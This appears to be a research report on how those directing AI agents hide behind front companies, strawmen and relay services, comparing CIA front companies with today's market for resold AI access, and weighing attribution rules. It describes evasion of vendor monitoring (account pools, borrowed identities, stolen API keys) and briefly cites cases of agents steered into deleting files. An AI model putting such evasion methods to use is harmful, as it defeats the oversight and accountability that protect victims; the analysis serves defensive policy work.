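# Front companies, strawmen and AI agents: how the party directing an agent can be hidden, and which attribution rules would reveal it

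## The people and companies behind an AI agent

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to plan and to act through tools such as browsers, email or code. It works for a principal, the person, company or state whose instructions it carries out. Some principals want to stay hidden, and governments had ways of doing this long before AI. Their intelligence services give officers non-official cover, a false role outside government. They also work through front companies, which look independent but are secretly controlled by someone else, and through strawmen, real people or firms that lend their names to another party's accounts and purchases. Whoever directs an AI agent could try something similar with an account at an AI company, a reseller of access, or a shell company (a registered company with little or no business of its own).

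Attribution means establishing who is behind an act. Technical attribution finds the source, such as the account from which a fraudulent agent called its model, while legal attribution assigns responsibility. In *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) require two links for an agent's acts to have legal consequences, one from the action to the agent and one from the agent to a definite legal person. Monitoring alone does not supply the second link, so a victim could follow everything the agent does and still have nobody to sue.

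### What makes software an agent

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) found no consensus on what an AI agent is when it wrote its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), so it listed common features instead: a degree of independent planning, deciding and acting, over several steps, towards a goal that a user sets. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition to decide which products to catalogue. It requires a product to do most of a task without continuous human input, make at least three tool calls on its own in pursuit of a high-level goal, change things in its environment, and cope with vague instructions. Thirty products met these criteria and others on reach and availability. A system that drafts an email, sends it, reads the reply and answers would probably qualify, but a chatbot that only drafts the email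 for its user to send would not.

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that AI agents are not legal entities, so it helps courts and other institutions to be able to connect an agent's actions to a person or corporation. They compare this to the way a licence plate and a registry tie a car to a driver.

*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that in agency law, a human agent consents to act on another person's behalf and under that person's control, and owes that person loyalty. Software does not consent, so the party behind an AI agent is not its "principal" in the full legal sense. In this report, "principal" means only the party whose instructions the AI agent carries out, however a court might classify the relationship.

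### Who can stand behind one

The developer is whoever trained the model or built the agent product on top of it, and these are often two different firms. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 products they studied ran on just three families of models: GPT, Claude and Gemini. HubSpot, which makes business software, sells agents that run on OpenAI's models. Its business customers configure these agents without being able to inspect the underlying model, and may use them in ways HubSpot could not foresee.

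*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes the developer as a third person in the room with the user and the agent. Before the user asks for anything, the developer has already fixed what the agent is able and allowed to do, partly through a system prompt, a standing text that accompanies every request. The developer therefore influences everything the agent does, usually without having ordered any of it.

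The vendor is the company that hosts the model and records each call to it against an account. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are vendors of models they trained themselves, but some companies host and sell access to open-weight models that others trained. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) note in *International AI Safety Report* that people can then use and modify it without the original developer's oversight. A principal with enough hardware can also run such a model privately, with no vendor and no outside log.

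The account holder is the person or company in whose name the access is registered. Under the services agreement of OpenAI (2025), the customer is responsible for all activity under its account, including what its own end users do, and may not resell or lease access to the account. OpenAI (2026) kept both clauses in the version that the US government's purchasing agency approved in April 2026. The same contract, however, lets a customer build an application on the model and give end users access through it. Vendors therefore serve many firms whose customers they do not know, and this is not suspicious. A reseller, which buys model access and sells it on, also sits between the vendor and whoever uses the model, though it may need a separate agreement to do so legitimately.

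That leaves the user, who gives the instructions. Feng, McDonald and Zhang, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), define the user as the entity, human or AI, that makes the initial request. A person may ask one agent for help, and that agent may pass part of the job to another, whose immediate user is then software. To find the principal, an investigator has to trace the requests back to a person, a company or a state.

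One organisation can fill several of these roles. A bank that builds its own agent and uses it on its own accounts is product developer, account holder and principal at once, and IMDA's map of the industry allows for such overlaps. IMDA also holds that organisations deploying agents stay accountable for what the agents do, which works well for the bank because it has no reason to hide.

### Three questions in one

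Asking who directs an AI agent involves three questions: whose account made the model calls, who gave the instructions, and who is legally responsible. When someone uses a personal subscription to book a holiday, the same person is the answer to all three, and much of the technical literature assumes this ordinary case. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel et al., 2026) defines an "operator" who builds and deploys the agent and also holds the account. *Owner-Harm* (2026) defines an "owner" who deploys the agent, grants it access to resources and is accountable for its actions. These simplifications are reasonable for the problems those papers address, but they fail when an intermediary stands between the account holder and the person giving the instructions.

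Responsibility can be hard to assign even without a front company or strawman. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) includes case studies in which people other than the nominal owner steered an agent into acting against the owner's interests, by deleting files or exhausting resources. The paper leaves open whether responsibility lay with the owner who set up the agent, the user who triggered the harm or the organisation that deployed the system.

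*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reports a test from the legal scholar Anat Lior for identifying an AI agent's principal. The test considers a party's level of involvement, its supervisory power and its ability to control the agent's actions directly. Lior accepts that an agent may have several principals at once, such as a developer and a deployer, and that they may be jointly liable. A reseller that merely forwards requests seems a weak candidate under this test, even though the account is in its name, so identifying the account holder may not identify the principal.

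### An invented chain

Suppose a ministry funds a trading company. The company's only director is a nominee, someone who is paid to lend their name and makes no decisions. The company buys model access from a reseller, which holds the account with the vendor that trained the model. Staff at the trading company set up an agent, connect it to a mailbox and give it the ministry's instructions. The agent then writes to a victim, gains their trust over some weeks and persuades them to send money.

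The sections below test each attribution rule against this chain, asking which link the rule reaches and where it stops.

The three questions now have different answers. The reseller holds the account. The trading company's staff typed the instructions, but the ministry is the principal because the agent carries out the ministry's wishes. Legally, the reseller answers to the vendor under its contract, and the victim's most obvious claim is against the trading company, if the victim learns that the company exists. Holding the ministry responsible depends on proof of who controlled whom.

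| Party | What it can observe | What it cannot observe |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | The emails, the sender's address, where the money went | Whether software wrote the emails, which model it used, whose account it used |
| Vendor | The text of each model call and reply, the time, the session, the reseller's account | The agent's mailbox and other tools, the trading company, the ministry |
| Reseller | Its customer's stated name and payments, and any traffic it logs | Who funds the customer, and why |
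| Nominee director | The company papers that need a signature, and the fee | Perhaps everything else |
| Trading company's staff | The agent's instructions, tools and mailbox | Perhaps the ministry, if its orders arrive through a go-between |
| Ministry | The plan, the funding, whatever the company reports back | The vendor's logs |

The victim may not know that an AI agent is involved. Staufer and colleagues studied 30 products and, for 21 of them, found no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with AI. Six products used browser signatures and internet addresses that made their web traffic look like an ordinary person's. The trading company built its own agent, so it can leave out any disclosure it likes.

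The vendor has the opposite difficulty. Its logs may contain the whole fraud, but the reseller's other customers use the same account, and nothing in the logs shows which conversation was used to take a particular victim's savings. Chocron and colleagues call this the observability gap, where one party can observe the agent's acts and another can observe the account, but neither can observe both. They cite the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face had detected and contained an automated attack, and OpenAI had separately noticed anomalies in one of its own evaluations. The attack was attributed only when the two investigations connected. That case involved no front company. In the invented chain, closing the same gap would lead an investigator only as far as the reseller.

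### Missing, private and borrowed identities

The word "anonymous", which people tend to use for all hidden principals, covers three conditions, and a rule that fixes one may do nothing for another. Imagining that a court has ordered every record opened helps to tell them apart.

When an identity is missing, the court finds nothing because nobody recorded a name. The reseller might take payment in cryptocurrency and ask only for a username. Chan and colleagues observe that some online services can attribute an action only to a pseudonymous internet user, not to a particular legal entity. The obvious remedy is a duty to ask for and keep names. One form is identity binding, which means verifying a legal identity and linking it to an agent or its actions.

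A private identity is one that somebody keeps on file but does not show to everyone, so the court still finds the right name. This is common and often desirable. Chan and colleagues stress that linking an identity to an agent need not make it public, and they list risks to personal safety and to whistleblowers among the harms of losing anonymity. OpenAI's safety identifiers work on the same principle. The account holder attaches to each request a string that stands for one end user. Customers who follow OpenAI's *How to incorporate a safety identifier* first hash the username or email address, which turns it into a scrambled code. OpenAI can then tell that two requests came from the same user without learning who that user is. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes the same arrangement for a company that routes requests to several vendors and passes the code along.

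These identifiers give the vendor finer control. When OpenAI's systems flag suspicious cybersecurity activity, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned if the customer supplies identifiers, and the customer's whole organisation if it does not. But the identifiers are optional, according to OpenAI's *Safety checks* guide, and they depend on the account holder's good faith. A blocked user could return under a new account, and OpenAI asks its customers to have controls against that. In the invented chain, an identifier would let the vendor separate the trading company's traffic from other traffic sent through the reseller, but the company's name would stay with the reseller until someone with authority demanded it.

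Front companies and strawmen give the principal a borrowed identity, so the court finds the name of a real person who is not the principal. A competent check can catch a plainly false identity, such as a forged passport in a fictitious name. A borrowed identity is harder to catch because the documents are in order. Every record in the invented chain could be accurate: the vendor lists the reseller, the reseller lists the trading company, and the company register lists a director who exists and has agreed to serve. The ministry appears in none of them. Stricter record-keeping would therefore only document the wrong people more thoroughly, and a court order would only identify them sooner.

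He and colleagues, several of whom work for the Chinese state bodies responsible for a national identity system for agents, acknowledge that a strawman could hide the person directing an agent. Their system is a case of private identity. One agency knows who the person is, another knows which agents belong to a coded reference for that person, and only a legal authority that compels both can link the two. But somebody might recruit, pay or coerce a real person into passing the identity check, or steal that person's identity. Tracing would then work as designed but lead only to the strawman. He and colleagues expect a market in verified identities to develop around their system, as they say has happened under every real-name registration regime. Because the system verifies a person's identity once and not once per agent, one strawman can register any number of agents.

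## How front companies hide a state, and how they are exposed

Intelligence services have built real chains like the ministry's, and official inquiries in the United States and Switzerland have described in some detail how they did it.

### Official and non-official cover

An intelligence officer abroad needs a reason to be there. Under official cover, the officer's government provides one, usually a job at an embassy. The job title may be false, but the officer openly works for that government. The officer also has diplomatic immunity, so a host country that catches them spying can declare them persona non grata and send them home, but normally cannot put them on trial.

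An officer under non-official cover has no diplomatic immunity. They live abroad as, for example, a businessperson or an academic. A country that catches them can prosecute them as it would anyone else, and some countries execute spies. Services usually train these officers to deny any connection with their government, and an officer who keeps denying it cannot expect the government to intervene. Many captured officers have returned home through prisoner exchanges, but these depend on negotiations between states, and no officer is entitled to one.

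Services accept the risk partly because the host government has a list of embassy staff and can easily watch them. An engineer who would never meet a foreign diplomat may also be willing to meet a consultant. The other attraction is plausible deniability, which means that a state can deny its part in an act and nobody can prove otherwise. This is easier to maintain than secrecy, because a government can go on denying the truth for years even if many people suspect it.

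### Three kinds of employer

Most simply, a real company gives the officer a job. The company has its own owners, customers and history, so most checks on it find nothing suspicious, and only a few of its managers need to know about the arrangement. The service owns the other two kinds of employer, a company that exists only on paper and one that really trades but whose ownership is secret.

Much of what the public knows about the CIA's front companies comes from the Church Committee, a U.S. Senate committee chaired by Frank Church that investigated the CIA and published its findings in April 1976. A longer staff report, the Church Committee's *Proprietaries* (1976), stayed secret for years. The committee defined "proprietaries", the CIA's word for these companies, as businesses wholly owned by the CIA that traded as private firms or appeared to. Its staff also counted companies that the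 CIA controlled through a majority of the shares.

The staff report has counts of each type from between 1973 and 1976:

| Type | Number | What an outsider could find |
|---|---|---|
| Trading companies | 71, of which 21 belonged to one insurance group | Licences, tax returns, in many cases staff and customers |
| Shell companies under commercial management | 38 | A registration, nominee directors, books that could survive an audit |
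| Shell companies run directly from CIA headquarters | 31 | A registration, a lawyer's office as the address, a bank account |
| One-person businesses | 64 | A registration in the name of somebody who did not exist |
| "Notional" companies | About 215 | A name, a bank account and someone to answer the telephone |

Most of these front companies cost very little. A shell company typically had about $5,000 in capital. An import-export firm that did just enough business to explain one officer's presence abroad needed $25,000 or less. In 1973 the CIA set up a travel company in Southeast Asia for $5,900.

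Besides companies that provided cover, the U.S. Senate committee found CIA companies that flew cargo, broadcast propaganda and bought weapons without leaving a trail to the government. The insurance group began in 1962, after four airmen died in the Bay of Pigs invasion and the CIA had no established way to pay their families without revealing who was paying. The group eventually held more than $30 million in assets. It invested in securities partly for appearances, since an insurer with no investments might have seemed to depend on government money. Lawrence Houston, the CIA's former general counsel, told the committee that the group had operated for some time before Congress heard any detail of it.

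### What each layer conceals

The outermost layer of cover is the officer's identity. Some officers use their real names and lie only about their work, while others use an alias. CIA staff who ran the smaller shells signed for the bank accounts under aliases, so the bank did not know who its customer was. Each also signed an internal CIA declaration that the money belonged to the government.

An officer's cover employer has to explain the officer's income, travel and working hours well enough to satisfy neighbours, business contacts and immigration officials. Some cover employers can withstand much more checking than others. The CIA owned a group of security firms in the United States that did guard work and background investigations for paying customers. After the CIA improved one firm's premises in two cities, an official wrote that the cover would now withstand any inquiry "except that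 of an official Government investigation". The business never made a true profit, but its managers recorded a small one and paid tax on it because competitors would have expected a profit.

The employer's nominee owners and directors keep the service's name out of company registers and contracts. The CIA recruited genuine businesspeople for these roles. The Church Committee's staff explained that the CIA's finance office protected the agency against its nominees by holding share certificates, declarations of trust and irrevocable stock powers, which are signed forms that let the holder transfer the shares. A nominee who fell out with the CIA could not take the company. Written proof of the real owner therefore existed, but it was in a CIA safe, out of reach of competitors and foreign police.

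A front company's funding has to look normal for its line of business, mainly to bankers and auditors. The CIA recorded its payments as share capital or as income from sales that never took place. The notional companies posed as clients and "bought" services from CIA-owned firms. They also "bought" services from real American companies that gave CIA officers cover jobs, so that the money for an officer's salary reached the company as ordinary revenue.

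The last layer is the tasking route, the path instructions take from the service to the company. A project officer at CIA headquarters had routine control of each trading company. Four management companies, which the CIA also owned, directed many of the shells. An outsider would have taken a shell run this way for a small business with an accountant.

The CIA told other parts of the US government about particular companies when it needed their help, including the tax authority, the aviation regulators, the State Department and the Forest Service. If the tax authority selected a CIA company for audit, the CIA's lawyers disclosed the ownership and the auditors dropped the case. A front company working in a rival's territory cannot rely on the authorities there for such help, and its auditors may be the people it most needs to deceive.

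### Air America

Air America was the largest of the CIA's companies, with more than 5,600 direct employees and about $50 million in assets at its peak. It grew out of Civil Air Transport, an airline that carried supplies into inland China and was short of cash. According to the U.S. Senate committee, the CIA began advancing money to Civil Air Transport in the autumn of 1949 and bought it in the summer of 1950, partly to keep its aircraft away from the Chinese Communists.

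The CIA formed a company in Delaware to make the purchase. Under a later arrangement, a holding company called the Pacific Corporation owned 40 percent of the airline. Chinese shareholders appeared to own the rest, but they had signed deeds of trust in the CIA's favour. These strawmen concealed the owner and also made the airline mostly Chinese on paper, which gave it a nationality for the purposes of international law.

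Almost all of Air America's business was CIA cargo, flown under contracts that looked military. Between wars the airline had little to carry but still had to pay its crews, so the CIA created what looked like a military unit on the Japanese island of Okinawa and had it pay the airline to keep aircraft on standby. Anyone who examined the airline's accounts would have correctly found a government customer, but not that it was the CIA. The subsidy reached about $1.2 million a year and ended around 1958, when the airline began to make money.

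In the mid-1950s the tax authority announced an audit of a company that the CIA secretly owned. To test the company's security, the CIA arranged for the auditors to start work without being told who owned it. When the CIA later told the lead auditor the truth and asked what he had suspected, he said he had known there was something there and had concluded that it was "Rockefeller money". He had rightly sensed a hidden principal but misidentified it, even with access to the books and the power to ask questions.

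The CIA took longer to work out how to direct the airline. Houston described years of argument between the CIA's operations staff, who thought the airline was theirs to direct, and managers who wanted it run properly. In 1963 the airline's official board in New York set up a three-member executive committee that included a consultant to the CIA. The CIA then secretly added its own representatives. The board's minutes would have shown a company governing itself normally, even though the CIA, which owned the airline, took part in the meetings where decisions were made.

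Competitors were harder to manage than auditors. The head of Northwest Orient Airlines complained that Air America was taking his passengers. He knew about the CIA's interest in the region because he had chaired the Civil Aeronautics Board, the US airline regulator. In 1959 he took his complaint to the board, which heard both sides in private and decided in the CIA's favor.

### Crypto AG

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries, including Iran, India, Pakistan and several Latin American dictatorships. In *The intelligence coup of the century*, Miller (2020) drew on internal histories by the CIA and the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, to reveal that the two services had secretly owned the company and weakened its machines so they could read customers' messages. At times, including in the 1980s, roughly 40 percent of the foreign government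 messages that the US National Security Agency decoded and used came from these machines.

Air America hid the CIA's role in flights, but the Crypto AG operation worked through the product itself, which deceived the customers who paid for it. The company's sales rose from 15 million Swiss francs in 1970 to more than 51 million in 1975, according to a CIA table described in The News International's *The intelligence coup of the century*, a syndicated part of the same story.

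The Swiss parliament's delegation for overseeing the intelligence services (GPDel) held its own inquiry. Its report, *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), draws on the CIA history and on Swiss police and intelligence files. The delegation had no doubt that the history was genuine, but it found some of the details about Switzerland vague or wrong. American intelligence had used Crypto AG since the 1950s with the consent of its Swedish owner, and in 1970 the American and German services became joint owners. GPDel pointed out that a company based in Switzerland benefits abroad from the country's reputation for neutrality, which gives foreign services a reason to hide behind one.

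A few executives knew who the owners were, but others, including at least some of the sales staff, did not, so they could promote the product without knowingly lying. When the company was broken up in 2018, Liechtenstein's secrecy laws still protected the identities of the shareholders who liquidated it. A register of beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company, is meant to prevent this.

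Swiss police had a chance to uncover the arrangement four decades earlier. In 1977 the company's former head of research and development told them, through army contacts, that German and American intelligence owned the company and that it deliberately built weaknesses into machines for export. He was right on every important point. The police asked the army's signals office for help, and in 1979 the office suggested obtaining a suspect machine abroad, which took until 1982. A year later the office reported that it could neither prove nor finally refute the charge, though the machine's circuits did not match the manual. By then the police had put off opening a criminal investigation.

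The second chance to expose Crypto AG came through Hans Bühler, a salesman for the company whom Iran arrested in 1992 and held for nine months on suspicion of spying. He had not known the machines were rigged. The company dismissed him soon after his return, and the press took up his story. In 1994 the police questioned him again, along with 20 other people. The justice minister wanted to know who owned the company, but the police closed their inquiries without finding out.

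Switzerland's foreign intelligence service, however, had held reliable information about the owners since the autumn of 1993. It was using this information to obtain technical details so that it could break the weakened encryption itself. It did not tell the minister responsible for it or GPDel, which the police were briefing on their fruitless inquiries at the time. The service later came to an understanding with the Americans, and GPDel concluded that Switzerland shared responsibility for what the company did. No defence minister learned of the operation until 2019.

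People outside Switzerland had suspected the company for years. Documents released in the 1970s showed its founder in close correspondence with a pioneer of American codebreaking, and careless public remarks by President Reagan tipped off some of the targets. The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines. The BND became too afraid of exposure to continue and left in the early 1990s, but the CIA bought its share and continued the operation until 2018, because many customers kept buying. The public got proof only in February 2020, after someone gave journalists the CIA's own history of the operation.

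### Brewster Jennings

A much smaller front was exposed within a few months. On 14 July 2003 the columnist Robert Novak named Valerie Plame as a CIA employee, citing two senior officials in the Bush administration. Her husband, a former ambassador, had publicly disputed the administration's claim that Iraq had tried to buy uranium in Niger. Plame was an officer under non-official cover. The column ended that cover but did not mention the company that had served as her employer.

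That name was already in the public record. In 1999 Plame had given $1,000 to Al Gore's presidential campaign. US election rules require donors to state where they work, and she had listed herself, under her married name, as an analyst at Brewster-Jennings & Associates. Pincus and Allen (2003), in *Leak of Agent's Name Causes Exposure of CIA Front Firm*, found that the donation was originally recorded as $2,000 from her husband. This was twice the legal limit, so half was recorded as hers instead, which left an undercover officer's false employer in a searchable government database.

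The entry did no visible harm for four years, since few people had any reason to look up Valerie Wilson's employer until the column appeared. On 3 October 2003 Novak read the company's name on television and said he was convinced that no such firm existed. Administration officials then confirmed to reporters that the company was a CIA front and that it had appeared as Wilson's employer on her 1999 tax form.

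Novak was nearly right about the firm. Dun & Bradstreet, a commercial directory, had listed it since 1994, with the words of its name in two different orders. The listing described a "legal services office" with one employee and annual sales of $60,000. The telephone number no longer worked when Pincus and Allen tried it. The property manager at the listed address, an office tower in Boston, had no such tenant, although records from 2000 were unavailable. A former intelligence official told the *Boston Globe* that the company had been just a telephone and a post office box, and that Plame had used better cover abroad.

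The damage could spread to Plame's contacts and to other people who had claimed to work for the company. A former diplomat told Pincus and Allen that every foreign intelligence service would have run Plame's name through its databases within hours, to see whether she had visited and whom she had met. Anyone she had dealt with, for whatever reason, might come under suspicion. The services could also search for others who had named the company as their employer, though Pincus and Allen could not establish whether there were any. A week later Vince Cannistraro, a former CIA counterterrorism chief, said that other officers had apparently used the same company, which put their work at risk too.

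### Rivals, employees and aircraft

Southern Air Transport, another CIA airline, lost its cover through people who did business with it. The CIA bought it in 1960 because Air America lacked a certificate that new military contracts required. It paid about $307,500 and made the purchase in the name of a former Air America board member. The CIA kept the ownership of the two airlines separate to avoid public hearings, but took much less care to separate their operations. Southern flew Air America's aircraft with staff who had transferred from Air America.

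When the CIA tried to sell the airline back to one of its former owners in 1973, rival airlines objected through members of Congress and federal agencies. Two of them offered to buy it themselves, and one bid about $2 million more than the former owner. They took their offers directly to CIA officials, bypassing the shareholders of record, so accepting would have meant admitting the CIA's link to the airline. The CIA refused, and one of the reasons listed by the U.S. Senate committee was that this link was still classified, even though it was "the subject of much public speculation".

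In March 1974 a group of the airline's employees sued the airline and the CIA, arguing among other things that they were entitled to CIA pensions. The CIA decided it no longer gained anything by denying the connection, and one of its senior officials set out the ownership in a sworn statement. The court dismissed the case, so the employees did not get CIA pensions, but the lawsuit had completed the airline's exposure as a CIA front.

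After the attacks of September 2001, the CIA again needed aircraft that nobody would connect with it, this time to move terrorism suspects secretly between countries, a practice called rendition. But aircraft are hard to hide, because they carry registration numbers on their tails, air traffic controllers log their flights, and hobbyists post photographs of them online. In December 2001, a Gulfstream jet took two Egyptian asylum seekers from Stockholm to Cairo. Swedish television journalists later obtained its registration number, which led through the US aircraft register to a Massachusetts company, Premier Executive Transport Services.

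Reporters who looked into the company found that its officers had post office boxes for addresses and almost no traceable past. The aircraft's registration number let reporters and a Council of Europe inquiry search flight records for its other journeys and compare the dates with former prisoners' accounts. The registration number later changed, but the manufacturer's serial number did not, so plane-spotters identified the jet again. The CIA also hired aircraft from ordinary charter companies, and a payment dispute between two of those companies led to a lawsuit in New York that put invoices and flight details in a public court file.

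### Bodies and online histories

All these covers depended on names, and an intelligence service can invent a new name for an officer but not new fingerprints. Many countries now record travellers' fingerprints or faces at the border, so an officer who enters once as a tourist and returns years later as a consultant under another name may match the earlier record. An officer who could once drop an alias after a single operation may now be tied to it in that country for the rest of their career.

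Cameras have had a similar effect. In 2010 a team of assassins killed Mahmoud al-Mabhouh, a Hamas commander, in a Dubai hotel. Police reconstructed the team's movements from hotel and airport footage and published their passport photographs. Some of the passports carried the names of real people who had nothing to do with the killing, which misled investigators, but the photographs showed the killers themselves. Britain later expelled an Israeli diplomat over the misuse of British passports.

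Online records also make it harder to build a believable past. An intelligence officer posing as a forty-year-old consultant looks odd without old photographs, colleagues or social media accounts, but using his real history may give him away. Leaked databases can reveal records that intelligence services never meant to publish. In 2018 the investigative group Bellingcat searched Russian vehicle records for a man whom the Netherlands had identified as an officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. His car and those of about 300 other people were registered at the address of a GRU unit.

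### Why the same weaknesses recur

Most of these failures began with something the front needed in order to work. Setting up a convincing company takes time, so an intelligence service has good reason to use the same one for several officers or operations, and one discovery then exposes several of them. The same is true of aircraft and management firms. Each salary or subsidy payment leaves a record with the payer, the recipient and usually a bank. To look normal, a front company must also file the same forms as other companies.

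An intelligence service can reduce the paperwork by keeping the company small, but that leaves less evidence that the business is real. Brewster Jennings could not pass a check by telephone. A real business passes such checks easily, but it also acquires competitors and employees who want pensions. By 1976, Houston thought another large CIA airline was probably impossible because everybody in aviation watches everybody else. The CIA had by then cut the number of its trading companies by about half from the mid-1960s, though the committee attributed much of this to a shift away from covert action.

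Outsiders were quite good at discovering that a company was not what it seemed, but they had far more trouble proving who was behind it. The tax auditor had Air America's books and guessed that the owner was Rockefeller, and the Swiss police closed their file despite having a well-placed witness. Public records did least to establish the link between the company and the state, and an insider usually had to supply it. Administration officials confirmed the link in the Brewster Jennings case, the CIA confirmed it in a sworn statement in the Southern Air Transport case, and a leaked internal CIA history confirmed it in the Crypto AG case.

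## How the user directing an AI agent can be hidden

The CIA had to found or buy its own front companies. Today, a person who wants to keep their name off an AI account can pay an intermediary, usually a relay that forwards its customers' requests to an AI model through accounts in other names.

Most relays exist because OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell access to their models in China, where many developers want them. Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, found in 2026 that professors, students, programmers and hobbyists all use relays, which Chinese developers call "transfer stations". Most of these customers are probably hiding only their location. But a relay separates every customer from the vendor in the same way, including one who is running a fraud or working for an intelligence service.

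### From account suppliers to customers

*An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) divides the market for resold AI access into four layers. At the top, merchants supply payment cards and accounts that they have opened in bulk. Account pools combine dozens or hundreds of these accounts behind one connection and switch to others when the vendor bans some. Relays sell access to the pools, with a price list and customer support, to developers, start-ups and larger companies. Qian also describes resellers who buy wholesale from a relay and repackage the access for individuals on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. Lenhard's company sells fraud prevention, and some of Lenhard's evidence comes from posts on a Chinese forum.

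Many businesses run both a pool and a relay, but Qian found that almost nobody runs the whole chain and that most participants never deal with each other directly. This makes the market hard to shut down, because new accounts can replace banned ones within hours. It also limits what any one participant could tell an investigator. A reseller on Taobao may know the customer but not whose accounts carried the requests, and the merchant who opened the accounts may not know who used them.

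Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes relays that open thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen cards. Since April 2026, Anthropic has asked some users for a government identity document and a live selfie. According to Qian, recruiters travel to poorer countries in Africa and Latin America to find people willing to pass such checks in person. Qian relies on informal conversations and desk research, but there is a precedent in Worldcoin, a project that registers people by scanning their eyes. Scans from Cambodia and Kenya sold on a black market for under $30. People who pass identity checks for someone else are strawmen, and they presumably know nothing about the eventual user.

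Other account holders have their accounts used without their consent. Anthropic investigated suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment for not publishing it. The suspects had stolen one victim's API keys, the codes a vendor uses to identify which account to charge. One attacker then used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain, while the vendor's account records pointed to the victim of the earlier break-in. The owner of a stolen account may also have to pay for the attacker's usage. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) puts the cost to victims of such thefts at hundreds of thousands in fraudulent cloud bills.

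Relay operators often conceal themselves too. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 relays that researchers had used in 187 academic papers. Individuals without a transparent identity ran 15 of them, and only one had a valid company registration. Four had closed by the time the study was published. Customers with complaints or courts issuing orders would have had trouble finding the operators.

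Yet resellers advertise openly on Taobao, Telegram and the software site GitHub, according to *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026). In one Beijing office building, six of roughly 30 tenants sell access to Claude and similar models, an occupant told The Information for *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. Qian explains that Chinese law requires AI services to register and pass a security assessment, but most relays do neither, and small ones usually go unpunished. In June 2026 China's Ministry of State Security warned developers about leaks and illicit data trading involving relays, according to *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026).

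### Size and price

The security firm Team Cymru scanned the internet for relays in 2026. It confirmed 10,867 in eight days of scanning data, and its count later grew to more than 80,000, which is why news reports of the study gave two very different totals (Markovic, 2026, *80,000 relay servers help users in China...*). Relays come and go, so the 80,000 may never have all been running at once.

Both figures count servers, which are a poor guide to the number of businesses or users because one operator can run many servers and one server can serve many people. In one cluster of 304 relays in the United States, Team Cymru saw connections from more than 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong. Over eight days in late August, these users uploaded about 14 terabytes and downloaded more than 7. The first 10,867 relays sat on 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11 percent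 of them, so no single company could have shut down the market by expelling its customers.

Companies also use this kind of software for ordinary purposes, such as saving money by storing answers for reuse (Cimpanu 2026, *Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity*), so running it does not by itself make a server suspicious. But Team Cymru analysed a sample of 100 of these servers and found that they mostly carried traffic from China to Western AI services.

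Relay access is cheap. Qian reports that a dollar's worth of use usually costs one yuan and that discounts are typically 70 to 90 percent. Of the 49 relays Lenhard tracked, the cheapest had a median discount of 97.8 percent. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or about $60.

Relays can offer a discount partly because some exploit free credit, split one subscription among many customers or use accounts opened with a stolen card. Some also secretly pass requests to a cheaper model. But several Chinese developers say the real profit comes from the logs, which record every prompt and reply. Programmers' sessions with an AI agent are valuable for training other models. In the spring, Qian could not verify how systematically relays sell their logs. Anthropic reported in September that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, had bought transcripts of other people's sessions with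 Claude from data vendors, which had obtained them from intermediaries.

A relay hides its customers from the vendor but exposes them to the relay operator. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* notes that the operator can read every prompt, although many sellers ask for no personal information. An intelligence service using someone else's relay would be showing its plans to strangers who may sell them. It might accept that risk for a small job, but a careful service would have good reason to run its own relay.

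Payments leave another trail, though the vendor may not have access to it. Customers usually pay through WeChat or Alipay, the two main Chinese payment apps. Chainalysis, which sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, surveyed 100 relays for *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) and found that 40 percent also took cryptocurrency. It also found that payments from wallets with suspected Chinese links rose in the days after American companies released new models, but it could not establish why from the data.

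### What the vendor can see

A vendor sees the relay's server where it would normally see the user's computer. The rest of the chain is visible to it only in part:

| Layer | What it provides | What the vendor sees |
|---|---|---|
| Account supplier | Accounts in invented, stolen or borrowed names | A name, a telephone number and a payment card, sometimes an identity document and a face |
| Account pool | Many accounts behind one connection | What look like separate customers, unless shared equipment or habits connect them |
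| Relay | A server, prices and billing | The server's internet address |
| Reseller | Relay access in small packages | Usually nothing |
| Customer | The instructions | The text of the requests, with anything it reveals about the customer |

Even the text of requests can be hard to use, because requests from many people arrive together. MITRE's *AI Service Proxies*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, warns that this mixing can make malicious activity hard to detect. Team Cymru, by contrast, could observe the traffic but not read it. It found 17 relays that sent Anthropic 58 times as much data as they received. This pattern could come from large-scale automated querying, but the researchers could not tell what anyone had asked.

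Users who hide their identity still have to tell an AI agent what they want, and this can offer clues to who they are. Anthropic investigated one account that had a randomly generated email address, connected through anonymous servers in the United States, and logged in through proxies it shared with a group of banned accounts. The account was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer spent about an hour drafting a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. The application described the high-containment facilities of a state-associated laboratory that nothing in the account's registration had pointed to.

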